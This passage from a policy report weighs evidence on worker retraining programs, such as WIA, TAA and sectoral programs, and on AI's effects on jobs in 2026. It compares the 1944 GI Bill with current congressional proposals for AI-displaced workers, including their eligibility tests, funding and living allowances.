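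Staff help raised earnings. People who got it as well as the basic services earned more than people who got only the basic services, by $7,100 over 30 months according to surveys and by $3,300 over 36 months according to official wage records. The smaller figure is probably more reliable, because the records cover everyone in the trial and do not depend on memory. Even $3,300 is a large gain from a service that gave people, on average, only 27 more minutes of one-on-one help, plus more workshops and skills assessments.

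The trial also provides little evidence about experienced office workers. Three-quarters of the participants had no education beyond high school, and a quarter had not worked in the previous five years.

### Programs built around one industry

A sectoral program trains people for well-paid jobs in a particular industry, such as health care or information technology. Community organizations usually run these programs and consult local employers about which skills to teach. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviews four randomized trials covering eight providers and 6,465 people, most of them low-income and without degrees. In the three trials with the longest follow-up, the programs raised earnings, and most of the gain lasted.

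| Trial | Length of training | Gain in latest year measured |
|---|---|---|
| WorkAdvance (four providers) | 2 to 32 weeks | 12%, year 6 |
| Year Up (ages 18 to 24) | One year, half of it an internship | 34%, year 5 |
| Project Quest (health care) | One to three years | 15%, year 11 |

The gains came mainly from better-paid jobs, not from more people having jobs. Katz and colleagues think several features of the programs explain this:

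- **Screening.** Applicants had to show basic reading and math skills and, in effect, motivation. Both groups in each trial had passed the screening, so it cannot explain the gap by itself. But employers may trust a program that vouches for its graduates, and the results apply only to people who could get in.
- **Recognized credentials.** An employer has little reason to pay for a certificate that a worker could take to a competitor. Sectoral programs pay for this kind of training.
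- **Well-paid target jobs.** Per Scholas, which taught IT, raised earnings by 26 percent in the second year of the WorkAdvance trial. St. Nick's Alliance taught skills such as pest control, for industries that paid about the same as its students' alternatives, and had little effect.

Two WorkAdvance providers at first tried to place about half of their participants in jobs before training them. They largely dropped the approach, and later participants, almost all of whom trained first, seemed to gain more. The difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that help finding a job did not fully explain the gains.

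Other organizations have had mixed results with the model. A later manufacturing program in Illinois raised earnings by 28 percent, but three health care programs produced no detectable gain within three years. Participants in those three received only slightly more training than the comparison group and aimed for lower-paid jobs than Project Quest's students did. MDRC, which ran the WorkAdvance trial, found that three of the four providers increased the share of people earning at least $40,000 in the seventh year, but it warns that not every sectoral program works.

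Expanding the programs could also reduce the gains. Looser entry requirements would admit people who might benefit less, and graduates might take jobs that other applicants would have gotten. Katz and colleagues cite an experiment in France in which helping some young job seekers reduced others' chances of finding work where unemployment was high, but not where it was low. A transition program would face this problem if AI left many people competing for the same openings.

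### Workers from jobs exposed to AI

The most direct evidence on AI comes from *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025), which covers WIA and WIOA trainees from 2012 to 2023. It counts an occupation as exposed if AI could do many of its tasks, whether or not employers use AI that way. It scores occupations with ratings from 2018 and classes the upper half as highly exposed. Customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks were among the most exposed trainees.

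The study estimates the value of training in three steps.

1. Take trainees with complete records of their occupations and pay, which leaves about 108,000 periods of training.
2. Match each trainee with someone who received only job-search help. The match must have left the program in the same year and come from the same broad occupational group and a similar level of AI exposure. The two should also be as alike as possible in age, education, location and other respects.
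3. Compare the pair's pay in the three quarters before the program and the three quarters after it.

Trainees from occupations highly exposed to AI earned about $1,470 more per quarter than matched comparison workers, a gain of roughly 14 percent. Trainees from less exposed occupations gained about a third more. Among trainees from highly exposed occupations, those who trained for less exposed work gained more on average than those who trained for highly exposed work. The latter gained only $1,040, or 29 percent less than the group as a whole.

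In 25 to 40 percent of occupations, however, the typical trainee moved to a job that was both better paid and more exposed to AI. Workers from legal occupations, mostly paralegals, ranked highest, followed by those from computing and the arts.

In a later version with data through 2024, Hyman and colleagues report that the gain for exposed workers rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 a quarter between 2022 and 2024. They attribute most of the rise to moves into less exposed work and a smaller part to courses that teach skills that complement AI.

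These results call for caution because the trainees may have been more motivated than their matches, although the two groups had similar earnings before the program. The follow-up was also short, at three quarters, and TAA's gains took years to fade. The largest gains came when employers were short of workers, but a review by the economist David Card and others of more than 200 evaluations suggests that programs work better in weak labor markets. If Hyman and colleagues are right, training would help least when AI had reduced hiring.

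This result conflicts less with the WIA trial than it appears to. If training had raised pay by $1,470 a quarter for the nine extra trainees in every 100 people, the average for the whole group would have been only about $130 higher. In the trial's surveys, a difference of about $340 a quarter between two groups was not statistically significant, so the trial could easily have missed a difference of $130.

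Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, found little improvement in 23 million records of people who used WIOA services, mostly between 2017 and 2023. They scored each person from −1 to 1, giving half the weight to the change in pay and half to whether the new job was less routine than the old one. The average score was 0.05, and almost all of the improvement came from pay. Of those with adequate job records, 45 percent returned to the same industry and 27 percent to the same occupation.

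Only about 5 percent of the people in these records received any training, so the study mainly describes what happens after job-search help. It has no comparison group, and the pay of people who enter a program at a low point often recovers without the program. It also leaves out people who did not find work, which makes the results look too good. Apprenticeships were associated with the best results, and older workers did worse.

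Jacobs and Canedy measured routine work because they think AI had little or no effect on jobs before 2023. By their measure, a data-entry clerk who became a copywriter would count as a success, even though AI can also write copy.

Neither study covers many well-paid professionals, who may cope better with losing a job. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* estimates that 23.9 million of the 34.7 million American workers in the quarter most exposed to AI also have an above-average capacity to change jobs. The estimate is based on the characteristics of workers in each occupation, so it cannot show whether training would help them.

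### Whether government retraining fails

This record gives some support to Solon and Gramm's doubts about government programs. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* urged Congress to let TAA expire because a 2012 evaluation and three earlier ones had found it ineffective. Those evaluations compared participants with workers who seemed similar but had not taken part.

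Hyman points out that the 2012 study followed people who had lost factory jobs shortly before the 2008 recession. Those who spent two or three years in training came out into a much worse job market than those who had looked for work immediately. Using a method that avoids most of this problem, he finds large gains, although they eventually disappeared. TAA therefore probably helped workers, but taxpayers may have gotten little back.

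The criticism applies to short, cheap courses that workers choose with little guidance. Jacobs and Canedy report that about 200,000 people a year receive WIOA training vouchers, which cost $500 million in total, or $2,500 each. Recipients can choose from more than 75,000 programs but have no data that would let them compare results. By one estimate, about 40 percent train for low-wage support jobs such as nursing assistant.

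The best sectoral programs and the quantitative courses at Washington's public colleges are evidence against the claim that government retraining does not work. Critics could reply that nonprofits, not government agencies, ran most of the sectoral programs. But the government can fund such programs without running them, and the 2014 Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act already encourages sectoral training. Choosing good providers is harder, and state agencies often failed to do it for the trade schools of the 1940s.

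### Living costs and years of study

Most displaced workers had much less time and money for training than GI Bill students did.

| Program | Length of training | Income while training |
|---|---|---|
| GI Bill of 1944 | Up to four years | Monthly subsistence allowance |
| TAA | Up to three years | Extended unemployment insurance |
| WIA | Typically about five months | No separate allowance; some drew unemployment insurance |

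Ordinary unemployment insurance replaces about half of lost earnings, usually for about six months. A laid-off clerk who started a two-year nursing course as soon as her payments began would have to support herself for the last 18 months. The GI Bill's allowance would have lasted the whole course.

The evidence suggests, but does not prove, that more time would help. TAA's gains faded only where training was short, and Project Quest's students, who trained for up to three years, were still ahead after eleven years. But in Washington, men who took a very large number of courses seemed to do worse than men who took somewhat fewer.

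An allowance also does not guarantee that people will enroll. TAA offered up to three years of training with income support, yet only 25 to 45 percent of eligible workers used the program.

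## Whether displaced cognitive workers would have jobs to train for

Even a long course with a living allowance does little for someone no employer will hire afterward. Few veterans had that problem for long, because employers hired millions of them within a year of the war's end. The prospects of people who lose cognitive work to AI depend on how much AI reduces hiring and how much more it can do by the time they finish training.

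### Employment in late 2026

By the most familiar measures, the American job market was strong at the end of 2026. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Among college graduates aged 25 and over, it was 2.4 percent. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that employers laid off only about 1 percent of their workers in September, and that the four-week average of new claims for unemployment benefits was the lowest on record.

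The low unemployment rate makes the job market look stronger than it is. Over the year, the number of unemployed people fell by 913,000, but the number of employed people also fell by 123,000. Unemployment dropped only because the labor force shrank by about a million, much as it had after the war. Only 328,000 people were discouraged workers, who have stopped looking because they think there are no jobs for them, so they can't account for most of that decline.

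Economists disagree about what this means. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, quotes one who thinks the economy is at or near full employment, with few idle people left to hire. But hourly pay rose 3 percent over the year while prices rose 3.7 percent, and employers struggling to find workers would normally have raised pay faster.

### Exposure, slower hiring and layoffs

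A bookkeeper's work can be highly exposed to AI even if her firm has never bought an AI tool, so exposure is different from job loss, though debates about AI and jobs often treat them as the same. If the firm does start using AI, it can lay her off, or keep her and not replace her when she retires. Most of the evidence so far is of employers hiring fewer people, not laying more off.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report that estimates the United States has about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. The report's researchers, at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, think employers never hired these workers. They caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree may also be responsible. The estimate also depends on the trend line, since white-collar work might not have kept growing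 at its old pace.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which draws on payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose about 10 percent in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (89 instead of 110 workers for every 100 at the start). That shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025.

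Workers over 25 showed no comparable gap. Among those aged 35 to 49, employment in the most exposed occupations grew by about 10 percent. Young workers in exposed jobs left or lost them less often than before, so the shortfall came from reduced hiring. The shortfall was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these patterns as early signs, not proof that AI caused them. They tested other explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in some respect. The table shows how far employment growth for 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged behind growth in the least exposed fifth.

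| What the comparison allows for | Gap, in percentage points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 | 11 to 25 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 | 10 to 26 |
| Working from home | 15 | 6 to 24 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9 | −1 to 19 |
| All three | 8 | −3 to 19 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap. Education explains about half, and the rest could be due to chance. Either graduate jobs weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI weakened mainly graduate jobs, and the table can't distinguish between these explanations. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and exposed and unexposed occupations had sometimes diverged before ChatGPT existed.

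Other researchers find little or no effect. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) finds no jump in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, whether compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one made the graduates' rate nearly two points higher, but that broader rate showed no significant rise either. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment had risen over three years for young workers with and without degrees, which makes AI an unlikely cause. It also finds that 85 percent of young graduates work in occupations that have grown strongly.

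Both sets of findings could be right. A graduate who can't get a programming job and takes one in a shop counts as employed, so Fairlie and Wu would see no change, while the payroll records would show one fewer young programmer. Some occupations have probably become harder to enter without a general loss of work, and AI is one likely cause among several.

A program for displaced workers would miss most people who are never hired because employers advertise fewer jobs. Veterans could prove they were eligible with discharge papers, and a laid-off clerk can show a termination letter, but someone who was never hired because a job was never advertised has no such document.

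Experienced workers' good results may not carry over to people who retrain, because those workers kept jobs in fields they already knew. A 45-year-old bookkeeper who retrains as a data analyst would enter her new field as a beginner, and employers in occupations exposed to AI are hiring fewer beginners. She would have work habits and judgment that a 23-year-old lacks, but the payroll study can't show how much they help, because it doesn't follow people who change occupations mid-career.

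### Demobilization and AI displacement

Demobilization happened once, so Congress could set a last date of service for eligibility. AI displacement will probably be slower and have no clear end. In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, a running list of views, the labor economist Berger (2026) expects a long series of irregular changes over years and probably decades, with some occupations changing fast. The consultancy McKinsey forecasts that about 11 million workers, with a range of 6 million to 16 million, may need a new occupation over the next decade (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026, *Workforce in motion*). Eleven million over a decade is about 1.1 million people a year, an eighth of the rate at which the armed forces released men in 1945 and 1946.

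Gradual job losses are easier to absorb, but losses from AI may come in bursts. Lichtenberg reports that Joseph Briggs of the bank Goldman Sachs estimates AI could displace up to 9 percent of workers, nearly 15 million people at current employment, and expects most of the disruption to come during economic slowdowns. Clerical and other routine jobs followed this pattern, falling in each of the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 without recovering afterward. If AI follows it too, a transition program would have the most applicants when employers had the fewest openings. The same person might also need help twice. A bookkeeper who used her whole entitlement to train as a paralegal would have no benefits left if AI then took over paralegal work.

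Half of veterans were under 28 at discharge, and many had never started a career. AI could displace workers of any age, though those who have lost ground so far are as young as the veterans most eager to use the GI Bill. Many of these young workers already have a degree, however, so another one is an odd remedy.

College graduates were scarce in the 1940s but are plentiful today, and new ones are struggling. The Russell Sage Foundation's *The Changing College-to-Work Transition and The Rise of Precarious Graduates* puts recent graduates' unemployment above 5 percent and above the rate for all workers, which had not happened for over three decades. About 40 percent of recent graduates work in jobs that don't require a degree, but that share has been about the same for decades, so AI didn't cause it. Employers paid a much smaller college wage premium in 1950 than now, so scarcity did not make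 a veteran's degree especially valuable. Today's average premium mostly reflects experienced graduates' pay, though, and may overstate what a new graduate can expect.

Demand is the largest difference between 1946 and now. In 1946 families had savings and many things they hadn't been able to buy. Investment in AI has created some demand, and is part of the reason manufacturing has added 117,000 jobs since December 2025, but nobody knows how long that will last. The Federal Reserve's chair, Kevin Warsh, has set out three scenarios that run from faster growth with stable employment to job losses and falling share prices, according to International Business Times' *AI Could Boost US Economy Or Cost Americans Jobs* (2026). Care for children, disabled people and the elderly is probably the nearest thing to a postwar backlog, since millions of families want more of it than they get, but many of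 them can't afford to pay for it, unlike the families of 1946.

### Training for work that AI may learn to do

A course in cognitive work aims at a moving target, because AI may learn the tasks while the student is still learning them.

The Remote Labor Index gives a sense of how fast AI is improving at paid work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025. It tests AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent managed 2.5 percent of the projects at the start. In November 2026, when someone who had begun a two-year course at the index's launch would have been just past halfway, the AI company Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

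The index shows that AI can now finish many whole projects, not just answer test questions, but it doesn't show how many jobs AI will replace. A freelance project starts with a brief someone else has written and ends with a finished product, while most employees also work out what needs doing, deal with colleagues and answer for mistakes. An essay from AEI, a free-market think tank, distinguishes what AI can do from whether it replaces workers, since software can draft a good legal brief before any law firm has reorganized to need fewer lawyers. A client who relied on AI for these projects would also have to spot the 59 percent that fell short. National unemployment fell while the score rose sixteenfold. Freelancers, the workers the index most directly concerns, may be an exception, because they appear in neither payroll records nor layoff figures.

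Whether AI can do a person's job seems to depend more on her daily tasks than on her skill or seniority. Jason Furman chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, a staff of about 35, under President Obama. In Furman (2026), *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, he estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council did. He says AI could do 95 percent of his own junior job there in the 1990s, which was analysis and drafting, but not the chair's job, which was mostly meetings, testimony and persuasion. He thinks most junior staff at the neighboring National Economic Council are probably safer than even some senior economists at his old council, because the junior staff spend their time running meetings and building coalitions. A training program that picks courses by job title would miss this difference.

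*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that the losses among young workers are in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures. Experienced workers gained in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and from mentors. If that pattern holds, it is a particular problem for schools, because the codified knowledge that classrooms teach best is what employers now need least from beginners.

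Jobs have always taught workers much of what makes them valuable. Justin Heck of the nonprofit Opportunity@Work told a Senate subcommittee in July 2026 that an American spends roughly 13,000 hours in school up to twelfth grade and 80,000 hours at work over a 40-year career (*Written Testimony of Justin Heck*, 2026). He worries about "gateway" jobs such as customer service, where a former cashier learns to persuade and to calm angry people, and can then move up to better-paid work in sales or human resources. AI can reduce the number of these jobs. It can also take over the hard calls and leave the worker supervising software, so that she keeps the job but no longer learns the skills she needs for the next one. Heck thinks this second effect may matter more, but he does not measure it.

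The GI Bill's on-the-job training fits this problem better than its college benefits do, because trainees learned from people doing the work. But such training depends on employers who want beginners.

Shorter courses only partly solve the problem of training people for work that AI may take over. Suppose that each year there is a 10 percent chance that AI takes over the work a course prepares people for. This invented rate illustrates how the risk adds up over the 20 years after enrollment.

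| Length of course | Chance the work still exists at graduation | Years of higher pay with no risk | Expected years of higher pay with the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | 97% | 19.7 | 8.0 |
| Two years | 81% | 18.0 | 6.5 |
| Four years | 66% | 16.0 | 5.1 |

The two-year student loses 11.5 expected years to the risk, mostly after graduation. Cutting the course to four months would recover only 1.5 of those years. Short courses also have a worse record, since the gains from Trade Adjustment Assistance faded only where training was brief. Choosing a field with a 3 percent annual risk instead of 10 percent would help far more, raising the two-year student's expected total to about 13 years, but nobody can be confident which fields have the lower risk.

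### If AI creates enough new work

Optimists expect new jobs to replace the old ones, as they have after earlier technologies. When a tool makes something cheaper, people often buy more of it. AEI gives the example of movie special effects, which employ more people now than before computers could generate them. People with higher incomes also spend more on things that still need a person, such as nursing or a renovated kitchen. According to Lichtenberg, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI to do for office work what cranes did for construction, taking over the lifting while people still put up the skyscraper.

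In McKinsey's optimistic forecast, Ramírez and colleagues expect the economy to create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, with much of the growth in health care, construction and management. About 60 percent of the growth would be in the highest-paid two-fifths of jobs. More than 70 percent of the decline would be in the lowest-paid two-fifths, mostly in office support, sales and transport.

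This case is more favorable to a program built on schooling. Roughly 85 percent of the growing jobs require a credential or certification, and only about one worker in seven could move into a growing job with little or no retraining. More than nine million of the 11 million people would therefore need substantial training. That is nearly a million a year, while about 200,000 people a year now get federal training vouchers. Many of those needing training would come from low-paid office and sales jobs and could not afford to study for two years without an allowance.

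If a license is required mainly by custom, however, dropping the requirement would be cheaper than paying for a million people to earn it. The forecast comes from a consultancy's model of a technology that is changing quickly. Health care, the main source of new jobs in the forecast, added 17,000 jobs in November 2026, compared with an average of 30,000 a month over the previous year.

### If demand falls for most cognitive work

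Pessimists think AI differs from earlier machines because it can learn both the old tasks and the new ones. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. Lichtenberg quotes the political writer Richard Hanania, who sees almost no movement toward that outcome and lists reasons managers keep staff they don't strictly need, including having someone to share the blame. Amodei has since put more weight on the possibility that when AI does 90 percent of a job, people do more of the remaining 10 percent.

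Berger raises a different objection, that forecasts of enormous growth together with mass unemployment rarely explain who would buy the extra output. The question is fair but not decisive, because the owners of AI companies could spend or invest the gains themselves on things that need few workers.

If the pessimists are right, training for cognitive jobs would mostly change who gets them. Suppose a city has 1,000 openings for office workers and 1,500 people looking for one. A course that helps 200 of them get hired still leaves 500 without work, because those 200 take places that others would have filled. A researcher who compared the trainees with the other applicants would still find that the course worked. Training people for nursing or the electrical trades would do more good, as long as those fields kept growing. But if millions of former office workers moved into them, pay there would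 fall, including for people already in those jobs.

### The full-employment argument

Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, concludes that the government should create the demand itself. His November 2026 essay is aimed mainly at plans to send every American an equal share of the gains from AI, either as cash or as company stock. He has four objections:

1. They undervalue the purpose and company that people get from work.
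2. They overlook how much workers gain when employers have to compete for them, which he thinks matters even more as AI spreads.
3. They would use up the money that could pay for new jobs.
4. They ignore the work that needs doing, above all in care and education.

Sperling's precedent is the New Deal of the 1930s, not the GI Bill. With a quarter of the workforce unemployed, Roosevelt's aides told him that sending checks would be cheaper than running work programs, but he chose the work programs. Sperling cites evidence that men who joined one of them, the Civilian Conservation Corps, lived longer and earned 4.6 percent more over their lives.

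The jobs Sperling has in mind in *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* are for care workers, teachers, school counselors and people who help former prisoners find work. He calculates that 20 million such jobs at $75,000 each, along with child allowances, wage bonuses and help for displaced workers, would cost about $1 trillion a year less than a universal basic income. The jobs alone would cost up to $1.5 trillion a year. Twenty million is nearly three times the number of Americans who were unemployed in November 2026, so a program of that size would make sense only after very large job losses. If it started now, it would take most of its workers from other employers. Sperling wants policies that the government can speed up or slow down as the disruption becomes clearer.

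Solon and Gramm would object that public jobs keep people from moving to work that private customers value more. This objection is serious when private employers are hiring but much weaker when they aren't.

The GI Bill's college benefits prepared veterans for jobs that other people's spending had created. Under Sperling's plan, the government would pay for the jobs and then train people to fill them, which would remove most of the guesswork about demand. But these jobs may need higher pay more than they need training. About 40 percent of the workers who support people with developmental disabilities leave within a year, and Sperling blames low pay. Free training would bring more people into that work without giving them a reason to stay, so the government would have to fund better wages first.

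## How current AI transition proposals compare with the GI Bill

Few current proposals for workers displaced by AI go as far as Sperling's proposal for public jobs. Most would pay for training or raise unemployment benefits, the same tools Congress used in 1944. GovAI, a research group on AI policy, reports in *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* that members of Congress introduced six bills on AI and jobs between March 2025 and March 2026. They mainly aimed to collect better data and support training through pilots, grants and tax credits. Larger bills followed in the summer and fall, but none had become law by early December 2026.

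### Five proposals

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced the *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (S. 5055) on July 21. The bill would create a temporary federal fund for training accounts and for grants to states, schools and employers.

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act on September 24, without co-sponsors. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) describes the bill's fund, which would start with $30 billion from the Treasury and repay it through new taxes on digital advertising, AI use and AI companies' "excess profits." The bill would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75 percent of wages for 26 weeks. It would also pay for service jobs that lead to careers built on human judgment and personal contact. Sperling supports the bill. In *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make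 AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), which Kelly's office published, he says more national service jobs could give experience to beginners whom AI is squeezing out.

Raimondo and Eric Holcomb, a former Republican governor of Indiana, launched the nonprofit RAISE US in June 2026 with more than $500 million. Its first partner states are Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah, according to ABC News' *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026). The group plans pilots that connect schools more closely to employers.

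The other two proposals are policy papers that Congress would have to turn into bills. *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Litan, 2026) proposes insuring workers against disruption from AI and estimates the cost. In *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published in November 2026, the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank, argues that uncertainty about how fast AI will displace people is no excuse for failing to help workers now.

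S. 5055 is the closest of the five to the education and training part of the GI Bill. The table compares the two.

| Feature | GI Bill of 1944 | S. 5055 |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Veterans with 90 days of service and a discharge that was not dishonorable | Workers facing job loss or disruption, with priority for six broad groups |
| Right or capped grant | A right for every eligible veteran | Grants, up to the amount Congress appropriates |
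| Living allowance | $50 to $120 a month, depending on year and dependents | No standard allowance; services such as child care, and possible pilots of wage insurance |
| Length of help | One to four years | No set length; the program ends after five years |
| Who approves training providers | State agencies, with no federal standards at first | Local areas, choosing from providers eligible under the 2014 workforce law |
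| Who administers it | The VA, with state agencies | The Department of Labor, through states, local boards, schools and employers |
| What officials must measure | No required measure of trainees' later jobs or pay | Employment, earnings, credentials and job quality, among others |

### Proving that AI took a job

A veteran could prove his service with his discharge papers, and the VA had to use its judgment only in unusual cases, such as blue discharges. If a program helped only people who lost work because of AI, officials would have to use judgment in almost every case.

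Suppose an insurance company with 30 claims clerks buys AI software in January, loses a large customer in March and lays off ten clerks in June. The company might have laid off six of them without the software, but no document shows which six. Its managers might blame AI to look modern, or blame the lost customer to avoid bad publicity. It would be even harder to classify layoffs at a travel agency that never used AI but closed because its customers now plan trips with a chatbot.

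Trade Adjustment Assistance had a similar test. Workers had to show that they had lost their jobs because of imports or offshoring. Some investigators approved more cases than others, so a worker's chance of getting help depended partly on who handled the case. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) concludes that the program failed to reach many of the workers it was meant to help. The Federation of American Scientists notes that a 2019 bill would have extended the program to workers displaced by automation. Officials would then have had to identify a cause even harder to see than imports. GovAI questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI.

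Even a fairly accurate test would make many mistakes. Suppose 100 people lose office jobs, 30 of them because of AI, and an investigator judges each case correctly 80 percent of the time. She would approve 24 of the 30 and wrongly refuse six. She would also approve 14 of the other 70, so more than a third of the people she approved would not qualify. The remaining 56 would get nothing, although they lost the same kind of job and might be just as badly off.

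A separate program for AI would cost less than a broader one, which gives its supporters a reason to accept these mistakes. *Resilient by Design* proposes longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance for workers displaced by AI. It also proposes a small cash payment to everyone, which the government could increase if jobs became scarce. Recipients of that payment would not have to show that AI caused their job loss.

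The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* takes the opposite view, that workers who lose jobs will need help whatever happens with AI. Brookings' *Automation and AI will disrupt the American labor force* similarly recommends a benefit for all displaced workers, with automatic career counseling, training and income support.

The drawback is that so many people would qualify. Employers laid off roughly 1.6 million people, about 1 percent of their workers, in September 2026. At that rate they would lay off about 19 million a year, while McKinsey expects about 1.1 million a year to need a new occupation. Most of the 19 million would probably find similar work without retraining, so a program could limit its larger benefits to people with several years in the lost job or a lasting fall in pay. Officials could check both in wage records. These limits would fit the evidence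 on who loses most after a layoff, but they would exclude young people who never got a first job.

S. 5055 would not require workers to show that AI was the sole or main cause of their employment problems. The Department of Labor would use statistics such as unemployment claims, hiring trends and exposure to AI to decide which groups get priority. One priority group is recent graduates and beginners in fields where hiring is falling. This would help people whom unemployment insurance usually leaves out. According to Equitable Growth, the insurance excludes almost all new entrants to the workforce and most freelancers.

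But the priority groups may be too broad to determine who gets help. One of them is workers who want to move into a growing field, which could describe almost any applicant. If 500,000 people had priority and the money covered 50,000, local officials would have to choose among them. In the 1940s, local discretion let officials treat equally entitled veterans unequally.

Eighteen months after passing the GI Bill, Congress dropped the law's test of whether the war had interrupted a veteran's schooling. This is only one case, but that was a much simpler question than whether AI caused a layoff.

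### A right or a capped grant

Because the GI Bill's education benefits were a right, spending rose with the number of veterans who enrolled. Black veterans in the South often could not find a college place, but not because federal funding had run out. Under S. 5055, the government could spend from the fund only what Congress allowed in its regular spending laws. The bill would also divide the training accounts among local areas in the same proportions as existing federal training money, so a city with a sudden wave of office layoffs would get a larger share only if the existing formula gave it one.

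S. 5055 would end bonus depreciation for equipment in AI data centers and transfer the extra tax revenue to the fund each year. Bonus depreciation lets companies deduct the full cost of some equipment from their taxable income in the year they start using it.

The extra revenue would come early and then shrink. Suppose a company buys $100 million of servers, pays tax at 21 percent and must deduct the cost evenly over five years. In the first year it can deduct $20 million instead of $100 million, so it pays $16.8 million more in tax. In each of the next four years it deducts $20 million that it would otherwise have deducted in the first year, so it pays $4.2 million less. The company pays the same total, only sooner. The fund would take in extra money while companies were building more data centers each year, and could run out if they stopped.

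Kelly's fund would also depend on how well technology companies do, as Roll Call points out, and his office gave no estimate of what the taxes would raise. A slump in the AI industry could put people out of work and reduce the money to help them at the same time. Congress could protect the benefit by guaranteeing it and covering any shortfall from general revenue.

The GI Bill is good evidence that a right to benefits can reach millions of people within a few years, but weaker evidence that such a right is good value, because the government also paid for many years of college that veterans would have completed anyway.

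### Money to live on

Kelly's 75 percent rate replaces a larger share of wages than the GI Bill's subsistence allowance did. But veterans could draw the allowance for up to four years, while Kelly's minimum lasts 26 weeks. Over a two-year course, 26 weeks at 75 percent replaces about 19 percent of lost wages.

Another Senate bill, the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, would lengthen unemployment benefits in a bad economy, to up to 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon introduced it in October with three Democratic co-sponsors. The GI Bill's readjustment allowance also lasted up to 52 weeks, but it did not depend on the unemployment rate. Unemployment stayed below 8.5 percent throughout the late 1940s, so veterans would not have qualified for the full 52 weeks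 in those years under Wyden's threshold.

Unemployment insurance is an awkward way to pay for study. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* explains that workers generally need about 12 months of sufficient earnings and have to be looking for work. A full-time student can't easily look for work, so she would need her state to approve the course to receive benefits.

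S. 5055 does not include a regular allowance. The Department of Labor could provide services such as housing, child care and transportation, and could run pilots of wage insurance or extra unemployment benefits. A laid-off clerk might get her course paid for and still be unable to afford two years without a wage.

The GI Bill's record moderately supports an allowance that lasts as long as the course, because veterans' benefits seem to have done more to help students finish college than to start it. But no study has separated the effect of the allowance from that of free tuition. The Post-9/11 GI Bill also shows that generous living payments can coincide with lower earnings when students choose weak schools.

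### The cost of a GI Bill allowance for 100,000 office workers

The cost of copying the GI Bill's allowance depends mostly on what the workers would otherwise earn. The gain that Hyman and colleagues found for trainees from jobs exposed to AI, $1,470 a quarter or about 14 percent, implies earnings of about $10,500 a quarter without the training, or $42,000 a year. The estimate rests on three other assumptions:

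1. The allowance replaces the same share of lost wages as in 1947, which was 50 percent for a single person and 70 percent for a married one.
2. All 100,000 people enroll full time and stay for two years.
3. Their courses cost $7,500 a year, the median for Trade Adjustment Assistance between 2001 and 2016. Current prices would probably be higher.

| Cost over two years | At 50 percent | At 70 percent |
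|---|---|---|
| Allowance per person | $42,000 | $58,800 |
| Courses per person | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Total per person | $57,000 | $73,800 |
| Total for 100,000 people | $5.7 billion | $7.4 billion |

The allowance makes up at least three-quarters of the total. Federal training vouchers now average $2,500 a person, so this program would spend 23 to 30 times as much per trainee. If spent entirely on this program, the $500 million that RAISE US started with would cover 6,800 to 8,800 people, and Kelly's $30 billion would cover 410,000 to 530,000.

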